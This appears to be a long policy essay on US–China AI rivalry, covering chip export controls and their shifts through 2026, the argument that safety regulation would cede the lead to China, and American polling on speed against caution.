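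Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, told Sullivan that he expected the controls to hold China back for long enough if AGI arrived on Amodei's timeline or the one in *AI 2027*. He was less sure they would if 2030 came without AGI, because China might be able to build a chip industry in about five years. Sullivan answered that the United States should not supply its competitor with something so important to national security. That is a reason to deny China chips now, but it leaves open what happens once China no longer needs American supply.

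Labenz also compared the controls to the American oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor, which left Japan's leaders feeling they had to act while they still could. Sullivan thought the comparison failed, partly because Beijing believes it will soon make plenty of good chips itself. His reply is strongest if Beijing expects AGI to be far off. If Chinese leaders expected AGI in 2028, chip factories opening in 2034 would do little to reassure them.

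Sullivan favours diffusion to other countries. He would sell chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates if they met security standards, but would limit the quantity so that most computing power, and all of the most advanced training, stayed in the United States.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic is more definite about the date. In May 2026 it published two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects transformative AI to exist. In the first, Washington has stopped chip smuggling and the renting of chips abroad, and has made it harder for Chinese companies to train models on the outputs of American ones. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't match the 2028 American models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has failed to take these steps or has loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China may benefit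 more from them because it adopts them faster.

Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic presents denying China chips as a way to gain time for safety. It adds that governments would hesitate to regulate AI if the United States and China were closely matched in AI.

Neither scenario covers the case that makes the argument over controls difficult, in which 2028 passes without transformative AI and China keeps building chip factories into the 2030s. Anthropic addresses that possibility separately, by denying that controls do much to speed up China's chip industry.

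### Whether China would build its own chips anyway

Anthropic points out that China's main programmes for its chip industry, including Made in China 2025, began years before the controls. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures are good evidence that China will be short of chips in 2028, but much weaker evidence about 2034. Huawei's output can rise quickly even while it falls as a percentage of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's output is rising too.

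Chhabra thinks Beijing decided to become self-sufficient when Washington acted against the Chinese technology companies ZTE and Huawei during Trump's first term. From then on, Beijing considered it unwise to depend on America for advanced technology. By this account, selling chips to China now won't stop it from making its own, and the sales matter only for what China can do in the meantime.

Beijing's behaviour since 2025 mostly supports him. After Lutnick's remark about addiction, Chinese officials told developers not to buy the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules. When Washington later allowed the better H200, Beijing kept most of them out. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came only in August, by which time Chinese chips had taken over much of the market.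 By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026).

Offering to sell American chips to China does little to weaken Chinese chipmakers once Beijing has decided to protect them. It does help Chinese AI companies, which still want the chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Sacks could reply that China refuses American chips because it learned from years of restrictions not to rely on them. He may be right, but China's reluctance would still be hard to reverse.

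### Military hawks and supporters of a joint pause

Some supporters of chip export controls don't base their case on AGI arriving soon. When the Trump administration allowed H20 sales in 2025, a group of security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that it was endangering America's economic and military edge in AI. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could have made the same argument. Chinese forces already use DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, according to Anthropic, and more chips would presumably help them do more of this.

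For people who hold this view, the relevant date is when a war might start. If they think China is most likely to attack Taiwan within the next eight years, a Chinese chip shortage during those years is worthwhile even if China's own chip industry is stronger afterwards. If they expect a rivalry lasting half a century, they face the same objection as anyone else who supports controls on a long timeline.

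The opposite exception is someone who expects superintelligence soon but wants to sell China more chips. This person thinks that only a joint pause would be safe, and that China is unlikely to agree to one while the United States is trying to hold it back, or to accept a treaty that fixes it in second place. A larger American lead would also mean that Washington had to give up more under a treaty that set the same limit for both countries. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their main nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet arsenal had largely caught up.

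Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from a similar timeline. It expects talks with China on safety to go best when America is far ahead, because a large lead gives Washington more to bargain with. The two governments agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026 while some controls were in force and others had been loosened, so experience so far doesn't settle the matter. Supporters of chip sales can add that continuing them would preserve Brundage's penalty for cheating on a treaty, which is to cut off the supply.

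### Chip policy from October 2022 to late 2026

Chhabra says language model development was a big focus for the officials who drew up the October 2022 controls. Other people more easily understood the chips' use in computers that model nuclear weapons, although this accounts for a tiny share of the chips. Sullivan said at the time that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had got used to letting rivals have technology about two generations old. Chhabra thinks this made little sense against a country planning for war with America.

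Trump's Commerce Department blocked the H20 in 2025 and reversed itself the same year, after Huang lobbied the president in person. In December 2025, after meeting Xi, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Under rules issued in January, officials reviewed each application instead of presuming refusal. Exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the United States.

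Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", which is an argument for diffusion. In July he told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). He nevertheless pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

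The policy changed again in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia removed Huang after reports of extramarital affairs, one of them with a woman whom the US government is investigating for possible chip smuggling. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then publicly blamed the Commerce Department for delaying controls. He also said that Trump wanted China to get nothing better than the H100, an older chip than the H200 that Trump had approved, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

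Two days later BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres in third countries. The notice credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit, which the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives in a technical unit, equals the output of roughly 760 H100s. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil may need licences too. The rule also loosened some controls by formally repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, which set Biden-era limits on chip exports to most of the world.

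On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, but did not explain why. Three days later Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times notes that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, so this limit resembles the old practice that Chhabra criticised. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

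### Did officials' forecasts change first?

The Biden years offer only partial evidence that expectations of near-term AGI drove chip policy. Transformer dates the administration's growing concern about AGI to the period after ChatGPT's release, which came a month after the first controls. That wider concern can therefore only have strengthened an existing policy. But Chhabra and a few colleagues were thinking about language models earlier, so their expectations may well have shaped the original decision.

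The link between expected AGI dates and chip policy is weaker under Trump. Some new officials doubted that AGI was near, and chip sales became easier. But the administration banned the H20 and allowed it again within a year, and there is no sign that its forecasts changed twice in that time. Huang's lobbying is a simpler explanation for the reversal.

BIS said it tightened the chip controls in November 2026 because Chinese companies could get around the existing ones. It did not mention a date for AGI. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 to close the same gap in January, and the White House did not begin to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" until September, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. The new term refers to existing technology, and BIS now applies it to chips that are already on sale.

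Divisions within the government probably mattered more. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the unusual credit given to the Treasury as a sign that departments disagreed. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, says officials in Beijing also see those divisions as the cause. Huang's departure had also removed the most prominent advocate of sales.

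Bessent did make one forecast in November, that China's chipmakers were probably "many years behind". Such a forecast can support controls as well as a short AGI timeline can, because in the example controls pay off if AGI arrives before China's chips catch up. But only a very long delay would persuade people who expect AGI late. The institute's median expert gives AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050, so for that expert the controls would break even only if they held China back for about 24 years.

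## The argument that regulation would give China the lead

Chip controls are meant to slow China down. Many American politicians and AI companies are more worried about slowing the United States down, and argue that regulating AI at home would give China the lead. Their argument has four premises:

1. Rules would slow American developers.
2. The delay would be large compared with the American lead.
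3. China would not put similar limits on its own developers.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. A three-day safety test would barely reduce a US lead of several months, and a test that prevents a catastrophe might be worth losing the whole lead.

### How the expected date affects each premise

If AGI is near, rules are more likely to slow developers, because regulators often get faster with practice. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the example of new drugs in the United States, where the median review took 26.6 months before a 1992 reform and about 9.9 months in the most recent period. If AGI arrives in 2028, AI companies will face only the first and probably slowest version of any new rules.

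A short timeline also makes a delay harder to make up. An American company that loses three months to regulation in 2027 has plenty of time to recover them if AGI arrives in 2050, but may have none if it arrives in 2028. The US government would also have less time to find out whether Beijing will adopt matching rules.

The fourth premise is different because near-term AGI can make it more dangerous both to lose the lead and to develop AGI without rules. Two people who expect AGI in 2028 can therefore disagree about safety testing, depending on which danger each fears more.

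The argument also has a commercial version, for people who see the race as a contest for market share, as several of Trump's officials do. In this version, a delay of a few weeks is an ordinary business cost to be weighed against ordinary harms.

### Six weeks of testing and a seven-month lead

Suppose a law made developers wait six weeks for safety tests before they could release a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, or about 30 weeks. The delay would cost a fifth of that lead if China kept its own pace. Other estimates give different results:

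| Estimate of the American lead | Lead | Left after six weeks' delay | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, shortest gap since 2023 | 4 months (17 weeks) | 11 weeks | 35% |
| CAISI, for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | About 6 months (26 weeks) | 20 weeks | 23% |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months (30 weeks) | 24 weeks | 20% |
| CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months (35 weeks) | 29 weeks | 17% |
| Epoch AI, longest gap since 2023 | 14 months (61 weeks) | 55 weeks | 10% |

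The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. A newer Epoch AI comparison found a gap of six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (late November 2026).

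On any of these estimates, America would still be ahead after six weeks of testing. The delay would change the outcome only if America needed more than the remaining lead, for example to pause for a full six months and work on safety.

Whether the delay accumulates matters more than its length. If a company trains its next model while the government tests the current one, the total loss stays at six weeks. If testing also holds up work on the next model, and a new model comes out every six months, the company loses another six weeks each time. A 30-week lead is then gone after five models, or two and a half years. But if AGI arrives within a year, testing will have delayed only two models, and 18 weeks of the lead will remain. An accumulating delay is therefore a bigger problem for people who expect AGI late, although advocates of the argument usually suggest the opposite.

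Testing a model before release also doesn't stop the company from using it internally. If AGI matters mainly because it speeds up AI research, the company can use the model for that research during testing. Only a rule that covered internal use would take away this advantage. Such a rule might also matter most for safety, because an AI that is helping to build its successor could do harm before its release.

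These estimates of the lead have serious limits. They compare only models that companies have released, so they are a poor guide to what companies have in their laboratories. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models arrive in jumps and rarely have identical scores. If a Chinese model scores between two American models released four months apart, the estimated gap can change by four months depending on which American model is used for the comparison.

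The gap also varies by field. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, which Axios covered under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model never gained full control of the target software in 41 hacking tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one general index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

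Some analysts measure the gap in percentages instead. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, and Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure based on a single benchmark. These figures can't be converted into time. When the best models score close to the maximum on a test, months of progress may add only a point or two, so a lead of several months could look almost negligible.

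The example does not yet address the fourth premise, which can be assessed with the scale from the earlier decision table, where an American win is worth 1, a far worse Chinese lead 0.3, and a catastrophe 0. If testing has a 5 percent chance of making America lose a race it would otherwise win, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. Testing is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 3.5 percentage points. If AGI were near and this raised that chance to 20 percent, testing would have to cut the risk by more than about 14 points. Someone who thinks the total risk is only 10 percent would then reject even a perfect test, while someone who thinks it is 40 percent might still accept an imperfect one.

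### From SB 1047 to Trump's refusal to slow down

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose it. Transformer quotes the site's warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

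OpenAI used the argument more broadly in March 2025, in its comments on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan. It warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said state laws could weaken national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government instead. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the comments. OpenAI invoked China in support of every policy it proposed, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models.

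In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Supporters of the ban had said that the United States would lose to China without it. The Action Plan, published two months later, said companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer quoted in Mollenkamp's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, says that people use the race to "unlock" policies such as overriding state laws. He says these policies need to be judged on their own merits.

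Fifty different state laws could well take companies longer to comply with than one national law. That supports a single national standard, which could still be strict. OpenAI and Google had a stronger case for objecting to differing state laws than OpenAI had for proposing to replace them with a voluntary scheme.

Trump gave the simplest version of the argument on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that when he was asked in Ireland about slowing or regulating AI, he said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and blamed "negative forces" for warnings about things that "won't happen". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he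 also thought winning would help address the risks.

That last claim is the most important, because it would make the fourth premise unnecessary. If winning reduced the risks, there would be no conflict between speed and safety. Winning might reduce them if America used its lead to slow down later, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but Trump didn't say he would do that. Winning also wouldn't prevent an accident before the race ended.

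Nine days later Trump told the United Nations that people should call AI "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. Taken literally, "superintelligence" describes the kind of system that most worries advocates of regulation, but Trump was suggesting a more dignified name, not forecasting such a system.

His administration's main step on safety that month was a voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Under it, the companies would set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described this as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord avoids delays imposed by regulators, but because it has no legal force, each company remains free to drop a precaution when a competitor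 gets close.

Trump repeated his refusal in November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, where he called the United States the world leader in superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* reports that he opposed "robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) and The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) report "globalist regulation". If he said "globalist", he was rejecting international rules, which would leave room for American ones. But he also rejected "anything to control or stifle" the technology, which leaves very little room for American rules.

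The administration has been less permissive than these speeches suggest. In June it was still debating how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of safety and national security concerns, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). GLM-5.2 appeared during that debate. Officials who generally opposed regulation were therefore willing to consider restricting a release even while a Chinese competitor was catching up.

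### Abiri's reply

Abiri's paper is the most thorough reply to the argument. He calls deregulating to stay ahead of China the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts its aim of national security but argues that deregulation fails to achieve it. Adapting the Cold War idea of mutually assured destruction, he argues that when each country removes safeguards to get ahead of the other, both end up more vulnerable.

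Abiri first disputes that a lead can last. On one public ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. He attributes the change to cheaper training, openly released models and researchers who take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

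But even a short lead can last if the leader keeps advancing. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. To someone who expects AGI in 2028, America only has to stay ahead for two more years. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority were decisive, so this part of his reply is most persuasive to people who expect AGI late or doubt that being first would bring lasting dominance.

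Abiri also disputes that rules slow companies down much. Financial technology firms that joined a supervised testing scheme run by Britain's financial regulator got to market 40 percent faster than firms that went through its standard approval process. IBM says common standards for tracking the origin of data cut by 58 percent the time it needed to clear outside data for use. Abiri also cites research finding that environmental rules often led companies to innovate.

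This evidence shows that firms move faster under good rules than under bad ones, but not that they move faster than they would with no rules. The British firms would have needed approval either way. Even after the reforms that Abiri praises, a drug review of 9.9 months is longer than the average American lead over China in AI. He concedes that badly designed rules can be costly, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. His case would be stronger with an example of an AI rule that reduced risk within a few weeks.

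Abiri's reply to the fourth premise depends less on comparisons with other industries. He argues that a misaligned AGI might be impossible to recall or repair once it was in use, so rules would have to come before deployment. He also rejects the claim that democracies must build AGI first to ensure it has good values. If a company builds it in a hurry and protects it badly, others can steal it and remove the safeguards. Some researchers object that they need access to the most capable models to learn how to make them safe. Abiri answers that testing in stages would still give them that access. He points out that biologists paused some genetic engineering research in the 1970s, agreed on containment rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference, and then resumed the work.

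These points are persuasive to anyone who thinks AGI might be hard to control, but much less so to someone who thinks it will be controllable and fears what the Chinese government would do with it.

### China's rules for its own developers

China already regulates AI. Its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for certain services offered to the public and require developers to respect "core socialist values". According to Abiri, who draws on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, Baidu had to delay its chatbot for about six months while it waited for approval. A delay that long would use up most of a seven-month lead.

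However, Beijing has also softened its rules to help its companies. It removed a general licensing requirement from the draft before the rules came into force. Abiri reports that most leading models got through the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks this lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

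Chinese rules also focus more on political content than on the dangers that worry most American supporters of safety testing. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models, and refused none of ten tasks that involved building software exploits. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent this kind of use either. Yet *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model because of the cybersecurity risk.

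The third premise is therefore only partly true. China slows its developers down, but it has shown little sign of requiring the tests that Americans are debating. An American law on dangerous capabilities would restrict American companies more than Chinese ones in that respect, at least at first.

### Rules that protect the lead

Some regulation could extend the US lead. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through distillation. A law requiring AI companies to guard their models' weights and detect large-scale copying would take some effort to follow, but it would also slow China down.

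Tom's Hardware suggests that better defences against distillation and tighter rules on renting chips could widen the gap to as much as nine months. An increase from seven months to nine would give America about nine more weeks, which exceeds the six weeks lost to testing in the example. The nine-month figure is speculative, but the comparison shows that the effect of regulation on the lead depends on what a law requires. A government could require both security measures and safety tests, so that the time gained from the security measures offsets the time spent on testing.

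The Trump administration accepts part of this reasoning. In November it tightened the rules on chip rental, days after the United States and nine partner countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Officials who say that regulation would give China the lead evidently don't object to rules aimed at China.

### Who pays for the argument

Companies have spent heavily to spread the argument. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry. The fund opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has two political funds of its own and finances the American Edge Project, which ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China.

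Fewer rules would save these companies money, and several would also benefit from government contracts or faster construction of data centres. Defence contractors use the threat from China to seek more spending rather than fewer rules. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and its chief executive later took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war".

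Some speakers seem to have chosen the argument because it is persuasive, and they have used it for policies that had little to do with each other. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind China. His notes for the hearing included a similar argument against breaking up Facebook.

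Transformer has its own stake in the debate, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and has long supported work on catastrophic risks. The outlet discloses this and accepts that some people who make the argument sincerely believe it.

There is some evidence for that. Senator Ted Cruz warned against letting China lead in AI in 2016, two years before Zuckerberg's testimony. Members of Joe Biden's senior staff kept bringing up China in background conversations with Axios reporters, although their party was more open to regulation. But Cruz may oppose AI rules mainly because he dislikes regulation in general, rather than because of money or China.

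A better test is whether people accept policies that hurt their own interests to keep America ahead. A trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted stronger controls on chip exports, even though they would slow China down. This suggests that its members care more about profit than the lead, unless they agree with David Sacks that selling American technology is how to win. Anthropic supports compulsory testing, which would restrict its own models, and also chip controls, which it stands to gain from.

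Commercial interests also don't explain the dispute of September 2026 well. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, while Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving. A slowdown might help these companies by holding back smaller rivals, so the accusation of self-interest isn't absurd. But Trump was refusing a request from some of the industry's largest companies, so he probably wasn't just repeating what they wanted to hear.

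Members of Congress have used the race with China to argue for policies they already had other reasons to support. Mollenkamp reports that Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky used it to argue for more coal, while Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, used it to criticise Trump's chip sales to China. Representative Blake Moore, a Republican, worried in January 2026 that everyone kept talking about winning the race, and asked "what strategies do we have?"

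## What Americans choose when leading China has a price

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, and most also want their government to regulate it, so a politician can find a poll to support either speed or caution. Few polls clearly make people choose between the two goals, which is necessary to learn which one they would give up for the other.

### Questions without a price

The strongest support for American leadership comes from questions that present leading without any trade-off. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people from its American Life Panel. Respondents rated how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). 37 percent chose 10, and 72 percent chose 6 or higher. When RAND asked how concerned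 they would be if China became the leader, 72 percent again chose 6 or higher. RAND concluded that the public agrees with the White House that AI is a contest America must win.

That conclusion is too strong, because a score of 6 is only one step above the middle of the scale, and only about 56 percent gave American leadership an 8 or more. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found less enthusiasm among 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026. Forty-three percent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important, for a total of 77 percent. The two surveys may have found much the same opinion but used different cutoffs for support.

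RAND also found that people who said they were familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important than others of the same age, sex and education did, but were no more worried about China leading. RAND infers that Americans want to lead because AI looks promising, while their worry about China leading comes from their view of China in general. If so, teaching people more about AI would increase their desire for American leadership but not their worry about China.

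Only 12 percent of Pew's respondents thought the United States was ahead of China in developing AI, while 36 percent thought China was ahead, 18 percent thought the two were level and 33 percent weren't sure. The testers who compare the two countries' models put America several months ahead. This mismatch complicates every poll on whether people would give up the American lead, because more than half of Americans think there isn't one. Some of them may be willing to give up a lead they don't believe in, and others may want to hurry to catch up.

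An autumn 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, put human control of AI well ahead of competing with China. The poll surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Competing with countries like China came last among the goals listed in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, slightly behind promoting innovation. That low rating is informative because respondents could have called every goal extremely important.

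The industry's own polling also uses questions that don't require respondents to give anything up. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, reports that 69 percent of 1,978 registered voters would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the race. It also reports that 75 percent wanted a single national policy on AI, which would spare the group's members from complying with many different state laws. But when Fox News (2025) asked voters three weeks later whom they trusted most to regulate AI, slightly more chose state governments (26 percent) than Congress (24 percent). Voters may want a single national policy without trusting Congress to write it.

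Respondents to the CBS News poll wanted both to outpace China and to slow AI down. The pollsters did not ask them to choose between the two, so the results can't show which they wanted more. Very few wanted to stop AI completely.

### Making people choose

In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit organisation that advocates "a more cautious path" for AI, asked 1,040 Americans to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. According to TIME, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported the careful approach. But the question favoured that answer, because it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries and gave the fast one no comparable benefit beyond being first.

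In a second question from the same poll, half of the voters wanted America to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests. Another 23 percent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. The more popular option is cautious about the technology, but it relies on American power to set limits for every country. It also lets people choose safety without accepting any loss to China.

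From 12 to 15 December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether the top priority for American policy on AI development should be "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" or "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States". Careful development was chosen by 80 percent and rapid advancement by 19 percent. A Democratic and a Republican firm ran the poll together, which makes a deliberate slant less likely than in a poll by an advocacy group.

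In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026), head of product at the polling firm Change Research, reports on two of the firm's surveys. In March 2025, a majority of 2,299 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. In April 2026, the firm asked 2,702 voters about a larger sacrifice, and a majority still preferred stricter rules even if they might cede the lead in AI to China. Swartz publishes no percentages for either question and refers readers to a data portal. The percentages matter because a majority of 51 percent would mean something very different from one of 70 percent to a politician considering AI regulation.

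In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) put a similar choice to 1,000 registered voters. It asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might allow a country like China to become the world leader. Of those polled, 43 percent saw limited regulation as the bigger risk, 33 percent saw strict regulation as the bigger risk, and 23 percent weren't sure. Among those who chose a side, 57 percent favoured the stricter policy, which is compatible with Change Research's majority.

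Politico's September 2026 poll found the least support for slowing down AI to reduce its risks. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), a summary of the poll, reports that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk.

The table starts with questions that attach no price to leading or to caution and ends with the most explicit ones.

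| Poll | Sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 Americans | How important it is that America leads, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important it is that America leads | 43% extremely or very important |
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | How important several goals are, including competing with other countries | Slightly under half rated competition extremely or very important |
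| CBS News, September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Whether to outpace China and, separately, whether to slow down | Most wanted to outpace China; slowing down was preferred to stopping |
| AI Policy Institute, reported by TIME, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | A careful approach, or speed in order to be first | 75% of each party chose care |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to keep the lead | 80% careful, 19% rapid |
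| Change Research, reported by Swartz, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if American companies become less competitive | Majority for stricter rules |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Limited regulation, or strict rules that might let China lead | 43% called limited regulation riskier, 33% strict rules |
| Change Research, reported by Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if they potentially cede the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
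| Politico, reported by Goddard, September 2026 | Americans | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind | Split |

Even in the last few questions, the wording is only that America "might" or could "potentially" fall behind, so respondents have to guess how likely that is, how far behind America would be and for how long. Nobody asked about a tradeoff as specific as six weeks of testing that would use up a fifth of a seven-month lead.

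### Eight in ten for caution, or an even split

The same public could have given both the Fox and Politico answers, even though they seem to contradict each other. Voters in the Fox poll could choose careful development without accepting that America would lose its lead. They only had to rank one goal above another, and they may have expected America to stay ahead anyway. Politico's respondents had to consider the possibility of America falling behind.

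As an invented example, suppose that 45 percent of voters want caution even if China overtakes America, 35 percent want caution only as long as America stays ahead, and 20 percent want speed either way. In response to Fox's question, 80 percent would then choose caution. In Politico's poll, only 45 percent would accept a slowdown if respondents took the danger of falling behind seriously, even though no voter had changed their mind. Some group like the 35 percent probably accounts for much of the difference between the two real polls.

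The polls also bring different dangers to mind. Fox's careful option mentions risks and effects "within the United States", and many voters would think first of work and privacy. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that in April 2026, 56 percent of voters told Fox that AI hurts job creation and 63 percent that it hurts privacy. People who fear for their jobs may favour careful development without having any opinion on whether AI could destroy humanity. Politico's question named that larger danger, yet fewer people seem to have chosen caution.

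One explanation is that people doubt an American slowdown would make them safer. If "split" means roughly half on each side, at least one American in eight must think AI might destroy humanity but still not accept a slowdown that risks falling behind. These views are consistent if they expect China to build the dangerous system anyway. In the games described earlier, they would think slowing alone has the worst payoff. The same people might answer very differently if asked about both countries slowing down together.

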